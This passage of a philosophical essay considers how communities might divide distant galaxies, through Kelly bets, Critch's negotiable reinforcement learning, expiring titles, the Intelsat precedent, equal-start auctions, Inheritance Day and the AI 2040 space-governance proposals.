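| Galaxies staked | 26.7 | 15 |
| Galaxies if the probes find life | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Galaxies if they do not | 75 | 25 |

In general, each party's new share is its old share times the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the sum of these products for all parties. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' theorem, with shares of wealth in place of prior credences. The price of a ticket is the average of the parties' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

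Voluntary exchange can therefore produce the same changes as a reset. If A assigns an event a probability of 0.4, B assigns it 0.8, and the event occurs, A's share falls from 60 galaxies to about 43. The decision maker also moved 17 galaxies when her credence in theory A fell from 0.6 to 0.43, but here A agreed to the terms and might have gained.

Betting also removes an unfairness in one of the methods for adjusting savers' holdings. Multiplying each holding by the change in the theory's credence took a fortieth of all the resources from a theory whose credence had not changed. Suppose three parties hold 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 of the resources and give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. If the event occurs, betting leaves them with 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375, the same as under that method. But here the third party loses a fortieth of the resources because it sold tickets for 0.64 that it thought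 were worth 0.6.

### What the bet assumes

The result depends heavily on the logarithm. People who value resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good, have no reason to follow the Kelly rule, even if they bet many times. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues this against the common view that repetition alone justifies the rule, since the policy that makes wealth grow fastest is not the one with the highest average wealth. If A and B both value galaxies linearly, they will stake everything, A's 60 against B's 40, with the winner taking all 100. A expects 80 galaxies from this bet and B expects 60, so neither wants to stake less. Total utilitarians, the people most interested in distant galaxies, are also the most likely to accept such a bet.

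A and B could instead agree to smaller stakes. If each bets half the Kelly stake, A ends up with about 47 galaxies if the probes find life and 67.5 if they do not. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction of the Kelly stake is equivalent to moving one's probability part of the way towards the market price and then betting the full Kelly stake. Moving towards the market price is often wise. For example, in an online sports forecasting contest they cite, a simple average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

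The same consideration could stop the bet altogether. If B is as well informed and careful as A, its eagerness to buy tickets is evidence that they are worth more than A thought. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, perfectly rational traders who reason this way will not bet against each other. In practice people do bet against each other, and A and B may still disagree after each has heard everything the other has to say.

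Bets tend to move resources to better forecasters. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and different fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who had put its probability near two thirds. The market price had moved much as one person's estimate would if she were learning from the results, even though none of the bettors had changed her mind.

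The derivation also assumes that nobody tries to influence the price, which is more realistic for a hundred bettors than for two. A would sell and B would buy at any price between 0.2 and 0.6, so each will haggle. If the agreement calculates the shares from the probabilities the parties report, they have a reason to misreport them. Suppose A honestly reports 0.2 and B knows it. B does best, on its own logarithmic scale, by reporting about 0.46 instead of 0.6. It then gets about 61 galaxies if the probes find life and 31 if they do not, which it prefers to the 67 and 25 it would get by reporting honestly.

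### Critch's result

The mathematician Andrew Critch proved that parties with different beliefs will all expect to do worse if their agreement contains nothing like a bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) considers two parties who jointly own a machine that will act for both. They want it to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would improve one party's prospects without worsening the other's, where each party judges her own prospects. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the parties share beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights.

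This fails when their beliefs differ. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Their robot will divide a cake after seeing its colour. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

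A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If the weights are equal, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, whatever its colour. Under Critch's theorem, a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has observed. After the robot sees a red cake, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it still scores 20.

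If the parties have logarithmic utilities, the weighted sum of their utilities is highest when each party's share equals its weight. Consider a machine that divides 100 galaxies between A and B, with starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With logarithmic utilities, Critch's rule gives the same shares as the Kelly bet, so if the probes find life, A gets one third and B gets two thirds. If the parties instead value galaxies in direct proportion to their number, the rule gives all 100 to whichever party has the larger weight after the event, as in the bet where both stake everything.

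The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch notes that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal. A and B still need a reason to start at 60/40, and each will compare the offer with what it could get without an agreement. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she may prefer buying his information to betting against him.

It is also unclear whether Alice and Bob should want the bet. Splitting the cake gives them 40 units of value in total, while the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour. They both prefer the bet because each expects to win, but they cannot both be right about the odds. An adviser who did not know which of them was right would tell them to split the cake. For an entitlement theorist, their consent is enough to justify the bet, but someone who wants the agreement to make people's lives go well has a reason to keep the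 stakes small.

Critch and Russell (2017) say in a follow-up paper, *Servant of Many Masters*, that the result bears on treaties and joint ventures as well as machines. Treaties raise a further problem because states can break them. Once the probes have found life, A has to hand over nearly 27 galaxies and gets nothing more from the bet. A neutral trustee could hold the stakes until the result is known, so that A never possesses the galaxies it might lose. This would also spare A's descendants, who might otherwise lose their homes over a bet their ancestors made a million years earlier. Nozick could say that they inherited only a conditional title, but it would be kinder to bet galaxies that are still empty.

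### Why moral theories have little to bet on

Changing shares through bets works best when the parties disagree about facts. If A and B give the same probability to an event, the rule does not change their shares. Total utilitarianism and common-sense morality do not imply different probabilities for a star exploding or a probe finding bacteria. Lloyd's theory-agents disagree about which moral theory is true and what follows from that, but they agree on such probabilities because Lloyd gives each of them the beliefs about the future that the decision maker's own evidence best supports.

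Real communities disagree about facts, and those disagreements may have nothing to do with their values. If B's people are better astronomers, they could win most of A's galaxies over a long series of bets without giving anyone a reason to think B's values are better.

Critch notices that his rule makes a machine behave as if it were answering a moral question. The machine acts as though either the world works as Alice thinks and her values are correct, or the world works as Bob thinks and his values are correct. As it observes the world, it gives more weight to one of these packages, although Alice and Bob may regard their values as entirely separate from their predictions. Critch suggests that people who feel they have found the answer to a moral question by looking at the world may be doing something similar. That could explain the feeling, but it does not show that an observation such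 as the colour of a cake is evidence about ethics.

Shares can follow moral truth only if the parties have a way to test the theories themselves. One such test is the infallible oracle that Lloyd's two theory-agents would both pay any fee below 100 to consult. Without the oracle, they agree on a compromise worth 900 on both theories. If they consult it, the winner spends all 100 units on a good that the loser's theory counts as harmful, and gets 1,000 less the fee.

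This is the most extreme case of the betting rule. Each agent gives probability 1 to her own victory and 0 to the other's, so multiplying the loser's share by 0 leaves her with nothing. By her own standards, that outcome is worth −1,000 less the fee. An agent with any doubt would have to take this possibility into account. If she is risk-neutral, she should refuse even a free test unless she is more than 95 percent sure of winning. At a fee of 50, she needs to be more than 97.5 percent sure.

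Lloyd uses the example to show that his theory can explain why moral information is worth paying for. The decision maker herself thinks each theory equally likely. If she maximised the average value of the outcome, she would also consult the oracle at any fee below 100, because she would then buy the right good whichever theory is true. Her reason is better than the agents' reasons because it does not rely on two agents each being certain of winning.

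### What could stand in for the oracle

A and B have no infallible source of moral knowledge, so they would have to rely on a fallible one. They might appoint a panel to study their disagreement for a thousand years, or hold a vote after a long public debate. AI might help. Will MacAskill's post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends building AI tools for fact-checking, forecasting and policy advice, so that people make the most important decisions as wisely as possible.

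If the panel were fallible, the parties would probably be less than certain of winning, so the Kelly rule would leave the loser with something. Suppose A and B are each 90 percent confident that the panel will choose their own theory. If it chooses theory A, A will hold about 93 galaxies and B about 7. If it chooses theory B, B will hold about 86 and A about 14.

But A and B would now be betting on the panel's verdict rather than on which theory is true. A's people might be certain that theory A is true and still expect the panel to reject it, because they think philosophers tend to favor theory B. If both communities give a 70 percent probability to a verdict for theory B, the shares stay at 60 and 40 whatever the panel decides. The bet transfers many galaxies only if the parties disagree strongly about how the panel will vote.

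Choosing the panel could also become a fight over the verdict. B would want members who already lean towards theory B, and both sides would have a motive to bribe or mislead whoever was chosen. If the judge were an AI, they would have the same motive to bribe or mislead the people who train it. The parties could check the AI's record on questions with known answers, such as forecasts or mathematical proofs, but a good record there would not prove that it was right about ethics. They could at least require both sides to approve the procedure before anyone can predict the verdict.

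### Titles that expire

An agreement can also change shares on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorise them after a set period, such as 20 years. He thinks this especially suits decisions that we are not yet wise enough to make, such as how to use space resources. Thomas Jefferson likewise argued to James Madison that every constitution and law expires after 19 years because "The earth belongs always to the living generation".

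When a lease ends, the property goes back to the landlord, but A and B have no landlord. Their agreement therefore has to state who will receive the galaxies when the titles expire. If it names no one, a race to seize them will begin on the last day of the lease.

The length of the term matters too. Twenty years is long enough to test a law, but in that time a ship from here would cover only a tiny fraction of the distance to Andromeda. A term of a billion years would give settlers time to build, but it would also keep a bad division in place for that long. Near the end of the term, a tenant who did not expect to stay would have a strong incentive to burn the remaining fuel. The agreement could prevent this by letting tenants freely use the energy that stars give off anyway, but charging them for any stored fuel they consume.

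Forethought suggests that a term could instead end after a certain amount of computation. This makes sense if people who live as computer programs can think through centuries of argument in a few days. But if everyone's computation counts, B could end A's title early by running pointless calculations. If only A's counts, A could keep its galaxies longer by computing less.

### The Intelsat precedent

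MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a group of allies founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, and a limit on votes for new members guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. The most important decisions also needed some support from allies. European governments accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink by then.

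The renegotiation did reduce American control. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent and took the management of the system away from Comsat, the American company that had run it. The United States had the most votes, but it had agreed to a revision that it expected to weaken its position, and it accepted the result. However, it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them to be built on their territory, and it wanted to win friends during the Cold War. A community that already controlled 60 galaxies might not need anyone else's cooperation, so it might have less reason to accept a revision that weakened its position.

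The interim terms were to remain in force until permanent ones replaced them. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the committee's report. The members aimed to have the permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. Because the interim terms continued until they were replaced, the United States kept its advantage for three years past that date. Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

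Intelsat also differs from a division of galaxies because it divided votes, and reducing a country's share from 60 percent to 40 does not force anyone to leave their home. The agreement also required any permanent arrangements to safeguard the members' investments. A similar clause for galaxies might let settlers keep what they had built and reopen only control of the empty regions.

### Who decides at renewal

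If votes are proportional to galaxies held, A can use its 60 percent to renew its own title forever. If renewal requires both parties to agree, the result depends on what happens when they fail to agree.

| If A and B fail to agree | Who benefits |
|---|---|
| The old shares continue | A, because it keeps 60 galaxies |
| Each party gets 50 galaxies | B, because it gains ten |
| The galaxies become unowned | Whoever can seize them fastest |
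| An outside authority decides | Whoever has most influence over it |

The party that benefits from a failure to agree can delay the talks or demand concessions. If the default is to continue the old shares, A can keep its share by finding fault with every proposal. If the default is an equal division, B can refuse any offer that leaves it with fewer than 50. A and B should therefore settle the default when they sign, because they are unlikely to agree on one later, when both can see whom it will favour.

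Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows how hard it is to prevent a dominant party from controlling the renewal. It contains a draft treaty, modelled on Intelsat, for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The treaty is interim, and permanent arrangements must follow within five years of such AI being developed, or by 2045 if that is sooner. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founding members. The other voters could not reach two thirds without the United States, so it could block any amendment.

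The draft also lets an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AI has reached the required level. Anyone who controlled that committee could postpone the renewal, though not beyond 2045. An agreement about galaxies would have the same weakness if shares depended on a discovery and A appointed the people who announce discoveries. A fixed deadline would help there too.

Whoever holds power during the term can also change who votes when it ends. If each adult has one vote, A could use its larger holding to create billions of new citizens who share its values. If only the signers' descendants can vote, newcomers will have no say in a division that governs their lives. An independent authority might be fairer, but both sides would try to control it.

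A and B could reduce what anyone would gain by capturing a renewal if they limited what it may change. They might agree that no renewal can move more than ten galaxies or evict anyone from an inhabited one. A's people could then plan with some confidence, and nobody could take everything from them by rigging a single vote. But a bad division would take a long time to correct. If the parties realized that A should have had 20 galaxies instead of 60, they would need four renewals to make the change, and with terms of a billion years, many of the stars would have burned out before the fourth.

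## An equal start followed by free exchange

If A and B don't want renewals, panels or bets, they could use a pattern once, to settle the first division, and let the owners' choices determine every later change. Many people already think roughly this way. Equal shares seem to them the obvious way to divide something nobody made, but they also think a fan may pay to watch Chamberlain. The mixed view also gives entitlement theorists a reason why a particular party should hold untouched galaxies in the first place, which is hard to derive from their own theory.

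### Equal endowments and a market

The American economist Hal Varian set out a version of this view in a 1975 article, "Distributive Justice, Welfare Economics, and the Theory of Fairness". Everyone first receives an equal share of every resource. People then trade in a competitive market, where all buyers and sellers face the same prices. Varian called the outcome fair if it meets two conditions. It must be efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one person without harming another, and nobody may prefer someone else's bundle of goods to their own. Economists call the second condition "no envy", though it concerns people's preferences rather than their feelings.

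Imagine that A and B have equal claims to 40 near galaxies and 60 distant ones. A is impatient and values a near galaxy three times as much as a distant one, while B values them equally. At a price of 1.5 distant galaxies for each near one, A trades all its distant galaxies for all of B's near ones.

| | A holds | B holds | Worth to A of its holding | Worth to B of its holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
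| Equal division | 20 near, 30 distant | 20 near, 30 distant | 90 | 50 |
| After trade | 40 near | 60 distant | 120 | 60 |

B now has 50% more galaxies than A, but neither would swap, because B's holding is worth only 60 to A and A's holding is worth only 40 to B. More generally, when people start with equal endowments and trade at the same prices, no one prefers another person's bundle, because everyone has the same spending power and could have bought that bundle instead.

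The proof relies on common prices, which free exchange does not guarantee. Suppose a third community, C, has the same endowment and tastes as A, and B sells its 20 near galaxies to A before C hears of the offer. C's holding is still worth 90 to it, but it would prefer A's, which it values at 120. In a competitive market, A and C would have bid against each other until a near galaxy traded for three distant ones, and each would have ended up with 30 near galaxies, worth 90. An entitlement theorist sees nothing wrong with the private sale, because nobody cheated C. Someone who chose the mixed view because its outcomes are free of envy would have to require an open market, which restricts how owners may sell.

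Varian recognised that differences in talent raise another difficulty. A referee can give people equal land but not equal skill at farming it, so people who start with the same goods may soon envy what others can earn.

### Dworkin's auction

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same test central to his 1981 essay "What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources". He imagines shipwrecked people who wash up on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and no prospect of rescue for many years. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything there. Each receives the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money, and an auctioneer offers the island's resources in lots. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer. Anyone may then change her bids or ask him to split a lot, and he runs the auction again. It ends when everyone is content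 to stop, and nobody then prefers another person's purchases to her own.

Dworkin explains why the islanders need an auction and not just an official who divides the goods carefully. The official could trade everything on the island for plovers' eggs and vintage claret and give everyone identical crates. Nobody would envy anyone, but a person who hated eggs and claret could fairly complain that the official had favoured other people's tastes. Similarly, if an official turned every galaxy into stored fuel and shared it out equally, nobody would envy anyone, but people who wanted planets and starlight could make the same complaint. In the auction, what a person pays for a lot reflects how much other people wanted it.

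After the auction, Dworkin applies the test to people's whole lives, including their work. An islander who grows tomatoes from dawn to dusk will become richer than a neighbour who uses his land as a tennis court. The neighbour has no complaint, since he could have grown tomatoes too and preferred not to. But if he works just as hard as she does and earns less because he has less talent, he would swap places with her, and the division is no longer equal.

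Dworkin treats luck in a similar way. He leaves people with the results of gambles they chose, but thinks they are due something for bad luck they could not have avoided or insured against. The amount depends on what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk and started with equal money. Taxes then serve as the premiums and fund the payouts. A bears the loss if it gambles away 20 galaxies, but B may owe A part of the loss if A loses them because its people turn out to lack some ability that everyone else has, however long after the auction this comes to light.

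### Equality at the start and not afterwards

Dworkin rejects this mixed view, which he calls the "starting-gate" theory, even though his auction seems to provide the equal start it needs. On this theory, people who begin as equals and do not cheat or steal may keep whatever their skill brings them. He thinks it joins two principles that undermine each other. If equality justifies dividing the island equally on the day of the landing, it should also count later, when differences in talent have made people unequal. And if people may keep whatever they gain by their own skill and labour, the fastest runners should have been free to claim the best land as soon as they reached the beach. He compares the theory to Monopoly, where players begin with equal money and then luck and skill decide the outcome. That works for a game, but he sees no reason why a society should require equality at one moment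 in people's lives and ignore it afterwards.

An entitlement theorist can reply that the two principles apply to different things. On the first day, nobody has made the island or been promised any of it, so nobody has a better claim than anyone else. A year later, the tomatoes exist because somebody grew them, and the tennis court changed hands because its owner agreed to a price. Equal division is a way of dividing things to which no one has a special claim, so it no longer applies once people have such claims. Applying it only at the start is not arbitrary on this view, because that is when unowned things become owned.

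I think this answers Dworkin for the original islanders, though it leaves the untalented with a hard life if nobody insures them. It is much less convincing for their children, whose claim to the land is no worse than their parents' was on arrival. The reply explains why a child may not take a neighbour's tomatoes, but not why she should have no share of the soil. With galaxies, people may leave most of the matter untouched for a very long time, so the reply would cover very little of it at first.

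### Fair trades that add up badly

Rawls's reason for regulating institutions rather than single exchanges, given in "The Basic Structure as Subject" (first published in 1977), also counts against the mixed view. Even if everyone starts in a fair position and nobody cheats, many separate agreements and accidents of history will eventually leave some people with so little bargaining power that the conditions for a fair agreement no longer hold. A just process can then cease to be just, "however free and fair particular transactions may look when viewed by themselves".

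Fair bets can quickly turn an equal division into a very unequal one. Suppose 1,048,576 people own one galaxy each. They pair off and toss fair coins, and the winner of each toss takes everything the pair owns. The winners then pair off again. After one round, half of the people have nothing, and after 20 rounds one person owns every galaxy. Each toss was fair and voluntary. People who think that twice the resources are always twice as good have no reason to refuse a fair bet, and those who believe they can predict the toss will be eager to bet. But once the tosses are over, more than a million people need the winner's permission to stay anywhere, and the winner will set the terms of any agreement they make next.

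Rawls thought better rules for individuals would not solve the problem, because such rules have to be simple enough to follow and no buyer or seller can work out how her bargain will combine with everyone else's. He therefore wanted a division of labour in which individuals trade as they please within ordinary rules against fraud and force, and institutions such as inheritance taxes correct the combined effects of their trades. His argument is broader than Cohen's point about third parties, since the traders themselves may lose the conditions that made their trades fair.

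Nozick's defenders can ask what "fair conditions" means. If it means that nobody threatens or deceives anyone, the conditions still hold after the last coin toss. If it means that people have roughly equal bargaining power, Rawls has assumed a pattern. Nozick makes a related point with an example of 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who rank the other sex in the same order. The top-ranked man and woman choose each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25 possible partners. Nozick concludes that if these two marry, they do so voluntarily, because everyone else only did what they had a right to do. He says the same of a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation, provided that other people acted within their rights.

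The marriage case is persuasive because nobody has a claim to marry another person. On the mixed view, everyone starts with an equal claim to the galaxies, so the case is a poor guide to dividing them. The gamblers gave up only their own claims, not their children's. Nozick's proviso would stop the winner from letting the children die, but would probably leave the winner free to decide almost everything else about how they live.

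Rawls's argument applies less to owners who live far apart. It concerns people who must keep making agreements with one another, as tenants and workers do. Owners in different galaxies will seldom need each other's fuel or labour, so one may grow far richer than another without controlling any part of the poorer one's life. The people who need protection are those living in a galaxy that someone else owns, and they would need it even if all owners held equal amounts.

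### Inheritance Day

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (about 2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose an equal start for the whole reachable universe. They do so because they expect artificial general intelligence to make human labour worth little or nothing while the economy grows extraordinarily fast, so that only people with capital will have anything to trade. Redistributing existing wealth could give everyone capital, but its owners would resist, whereas resources in space have no owners. Continual redistribution also seems to reward people for having many children.

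They take the plan from K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). On a chosen day, which they call Inheritance Day, every person alive receives an equal share of everything in the universe that nobody has yet claimed. The shares are permanent and transferable, and are distributed only once. People born later depend on what their parents or others give them. Drexler thought this would "reward the frugal rather than the profligate" and let different groups pursue different futures.

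Peterson and colleagues also object to the usual alternative, in which whoever settles a place first owns it, because the race to be first uses up resources without producing anything. Forethought has the same worry about galaxies, where racers might burn whole stars to push their probes a little closer to the speed of light, though it is unsure how much they could waste this way. Assigning titles before anyone sets out removes the reason to race, provided somebody enforces them.

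The paper appeals to the Coase theorem to show that people would use the shares well. According to the theorem, if titles are clear and bargaining costs nothing, owners will trade until no further trade could benefit everyone involved. This would be true even if one person initially received the whole universe, so the theorem doesn't support equal shares. They have to be justified by the need for capital, or by the thought that nobody has a better claim than anyone else. The theorem's assumption of costless bargaining will also fail across millions of light years.

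"Gradual" in the proposal refers to when people get control of their shares. Most people have no experience managing capital, let alone star systems, so Peterson and colleagues would give them a small part at once to trade freely and keep the rest in trust for release over time, as rich parents do for young children. An entitlement theorist might dislike being treated as a child, but the delay doesn't violate his rights, because it is part of the title he receives and takes away nothing he had before.

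According to the paper, nobody has worked out what an equal share of space would be. People value different places differently. Two people can divide something by having one cut and the other choose, and mathematicians have extended such rules to larger groups, but the universe would be complicated to divide. Dworkin's auction would deal directly with differences in what people value, since bidders reveal what they want. Peterson and colleagues suggest looking at Poland's privatisation of state companies after communism, in which 27 million people received vouchers for shares in competing investment funds that took charge of the companies. If space were divided this way, each person would own a share of a fund that held many galaxies, and a barren galaxy would slightly reduce the value of everyone's share instead of ruining one owner.

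The rule against a second handout is the weakest part of the plan. Suppose two people each receive 12 galaxies. One has a single child, who inherits all 12. The other has six children, who get two each, and if each of them also has six, the grandchildren get a third of a galaxy each. Under Drexler's rule, the burden of a large family falls partly on the parents but mostly on the children, who chose nothing. By Dworkin's standards, being born to a spendthrift is a clear case of bad luck that nobody can insure against in advance. The paper partly answers this by citing the investor Jaan Tallinn's remark that a single galaxy could provide 50 star systems for each person now alive, and it concludes that even an arbitrary division might eventually leave everyone well off. That answer works for anyone who wants a home, since a third of a galaxy is a great deal for that purpose, but not for someone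 who wants as much as possible.

### Tradeable claims in *AI 2040*

A more recent proposal accompanies *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends how the world should handle advanced AI. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040, and people divide the cosmos only after that. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this part out of the main text and into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it odd to read about the types of auction used to allocate galaxies.

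The fairness of an auction depends on how much each person has to bid with. Dworkin's islanders bid with equal numbers of clamshells. If people bid for galaxies with the money they have in 2040, the auction will reproduce that year's inequalities of wealth in the ownership of galaxies.

According to critics, the supplement gives people claims to space resources, which they may exchange for assets on Earth. One critic, writing in the month the scenario appeared, reports that it considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, while conceding that this would be somewhat paternalistic. The same critic says it also raises the possibility of releasing 10 percent of the resources at once, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium, and so on. The epilogue, by this account, includes a plan to give a tenth of the resources to people who have behaved altruistically. Rich people still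 buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanently poorer class remains, though its members are rich by today's standards.

Varian's result does not cover such a scheme, because people start with equal claims to space but unequal wealth on Earth. Suppose ten people receive ten galaxies each. Nine of them have one unit of earthly wealth, and the tenth has 91. Everyone wants to hold half of their total wealth in galaxies and half in earthly goods. A galaxy then sells for one unit, and the rich person ends up with 50.5 galaxies while the others have 5.5 each. The other nine are glad to have traded, because their earthly wealth has risen from one unit to 5.5. An entitlement theorist would see only gains, but a believer in equal shares would object that just over half the galaxies went to the person who was already rich when the claims were issued.

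That result depends heavily on how much people want galaxies compared with things on Earth. A commenter on the scenario doubts that anyone could buy up many claims. Giving everyone a ten-billionth of the reachable universe creates so much new wealth that all the money on Earth might persuade only a small minority to sell, even among people who care only mildly about their share. The ten-person example supports this if people value galaxies enough. When they want to keep 99 percent of their wealth in galaxies, a galaxy costs 99 units, so the rich person's 91 units cannot buy even one more. He ends up with about 10.8 galaxies, and everyone else has about 9.9 each.

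But if people have no use for what they own, a shortage of money only lowers the price at which they sell. If the other nine wanted nothing from space, the rich person would buy all 90 of their galaxies for about 43 units, and each seller would be pleased to get nearly five. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people who get less and less out of each extra unit of resources will trade most of what they have to people who always want more. I think such sellers would be common enough to make sales frequent, at least of distant galaxies, although there is no evidence about how people would treat an asset that nobody has ever owned.

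Releasing the claims in stages would slow this down, but only if people could not sell later instalments in advance. It would also let people born in the meantime share in whatever remains, without taking anything from those who received the first instalment. That partly answers Dworkin's complaint about a single arbitrary moment. However, the instalments are hard to space. If each interval were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth would come after ten billion years, when most of today's Sun-like stars will have died and the expansion of the universe will have put many galaxies out of reach.

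Later rounds also give people a reason to multiply. In a world of ten billion other people, someone who made ten billion copies of himself before the next instalment would collect half of it. The critic suggests treating all copies of one person as a single claimant. That would solve the problem for exact copies, but not for large families whose parents raise every child to vote and spend as they do.

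### Shares that nobody may sell

The critic would go further and ban sales altogether. Everyone would receive a share of space that she could not sell, borrow against, or lease for a thousand years. The critic argues that people soon tire of larger mansions, but usable energy also provides years of life and thought, and 1,000 galaxies can provide roughly 1,000 times as many of these as one. Someone left with a single galaxy would therefore die about 1,000 times sooner than a neighbour with 1,000, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

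Anyone who expects such a future has a strong motive to use any available means to get rich before the division, including fighting safety rules that would delay a payday. According to the critic, the supplement describes a similar danger, that people who expect a division by bargaining power will compete for position as superintelligence arrives. The critic doubts that the tenth set aside for altruists would change much, since people would find ways to look altruistic.

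The critic cites Russia as a warning. After the fall of the Soviet Union, the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because some of the most valuable companies passed to a handful of bankers through a separate scheme in 1995, in which the state pledged its shares as security for loans it did not repay. Many Russians also sold because they urgently needed cash. In *AI 2040*, as Alexander describes it, every citizen receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so nobody would have to sell a galaxy to buy food. People could still sell cheaply out of ignorance, and a waiting period would help with that. The Polish funds would also help, but only while people kept their vouchers.

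A ban on sales has many precedents. People may not sell their organs, and Americans may not sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic also points out that nobody may sell herself into slavery. That comparison would not have persuaded Nozick, who thought a free system would allow such a sale. He would have had more trouble saying whose rights the ban violates. Nobody owned the galaxies beforehand, so a person who receives one she cannot sell has lost nothing. The Chamberlain argument does not apply, because her share never included a right to transfer it. Nozick could still object that the ban leaves her worse off, by her own standards, than a saleable share would, for the sake of a distribution she may not care about.

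The ban would also be hard to apply. The critic doubts that shares would lie idle, since an owner who never left home could have machines mine her galaxy and send the output to Earth. But if she may sell the output, she can sell all of it. A rich buyer could contract for every star's fuel without needing her title, leaving her the permanent owner of an empty region of space. The law could let her sell only the starlight, much as it might limit a tenant on a lease. Even then, she could in effect sell her galaxy by promising to run it exactly as the buyer wished.

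The critic's other idea is to allocate only the first 1,000 light years now and assign each further shell of the same thickness later, by some competition or public decision. Andromeda lies in about the 2,500th shell. At one decision a year, its shell would be assigned in about 2,500 years, a trivial delay for a journey of at least 2.5 million years. This plan doesn't restrict most owners' right to sell, but because nearly everything would still have to be divided, people would keep competing for advantage for a very long time.

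### A million galaxy owners

The loss from a ban on exchange depends on what owners could do for one another. Forethought describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. She values a galaxy of her own simulations 1,000 times as much as a flourishing galaxy, and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. Both kinds of value grow in proportion to the number of galaxies. The possibilities are as follows, where one flourishing galaxy is worth 1.

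| What happens | Worth to each ordinary owner | Worth to the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone simulates herself | 1,000 | |
| Everyone creates flourishing civilisations | 1,000,000 | |
| One owner simulates herself and the rest do not | 999,999 | 1,000,999 |
| One person owns every galaxy and simulates herself | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

Owners acting separately each simulate themselves, but if all of them switch together, each gets 1,000 times as much value by her own standards. A law against binding agreements about how to use their galaxies would prevent this gain. A law that only banned sales would not necessarily prevent it, but the distinction between selling and making such agreements is small, since an owner who permanently commits her whole galaxy to a shared purpose has done something very like giving it away.

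Ordinary exchange would not achieve the gain either. Forethought calculates that two owners who value everything in proportion to its quantity can at best double their value by trading, even if some use of their galaxies suits both almost perfectly. The thousandfold gain requires a very large number of people to act together, and each has a reason to stay out. An owner who switches alone gives up 1,000 and adds 1, so she would prefer that everyone else switch while she keeps simulating herself. Superintelligent advisers could make contracts easy to draft and hard to break, but Forethought now doubts that contracts would solve this problem. Owners might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and could honestly decline to contribute to it.

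Sales make matters worse if they leave too few owners. If *n* owners split a million galaxies equally, each values simulating themselves across their own share at 1,000,000,000/*n*, and values flourishing across all the galaxies at 1,000,000. Flourishing is worth more to them only if there are more than 1,000 owners. If trade or gambling leaves 900 people with everything, even perfect cooperation among them will produce only simulations. Each sale may have pleased both sides, but together the sales destroy a gain that everyone would have shared, much as Rawls feared.

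Forethought concludes that it would be best to spread resources widely and let a government tax the owners to fund shared purposes they vote for. The AI guardian on every probe could collect the tax. Forethought thinks enforcement could be fairly loose, because a few people evading the tax would not endanger the universe.

Nozick would object to the tax even though everyone gains from it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a neighbourhood of 365 adults who set up a public address system and each take a day to entertain the rest. Nozick thinks a resident who has enjoyed listening from his window has no duty to take his turn, because the others cannot create a debt by giving him something he did not ask for. By the same reasoning, an owner who is glad that flourishing civilisations exist has no duty to pay for them.

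The mixed view can avoid this if whoever makes the first division attaches the tax to every share, so that nobody receives a galaxy free of it. The fans' money in the Chamberlain story might likewise have come with a condition that large receipts were taxable. An owner then pays under the terms of her title, not in return for a benefit she never requested. But if later votes determine the tax's size and purpose, society has not left everything after the first day to free exchange. Voters could raise the rate to 100 percent, which does the most for everyone in Forethought's example.

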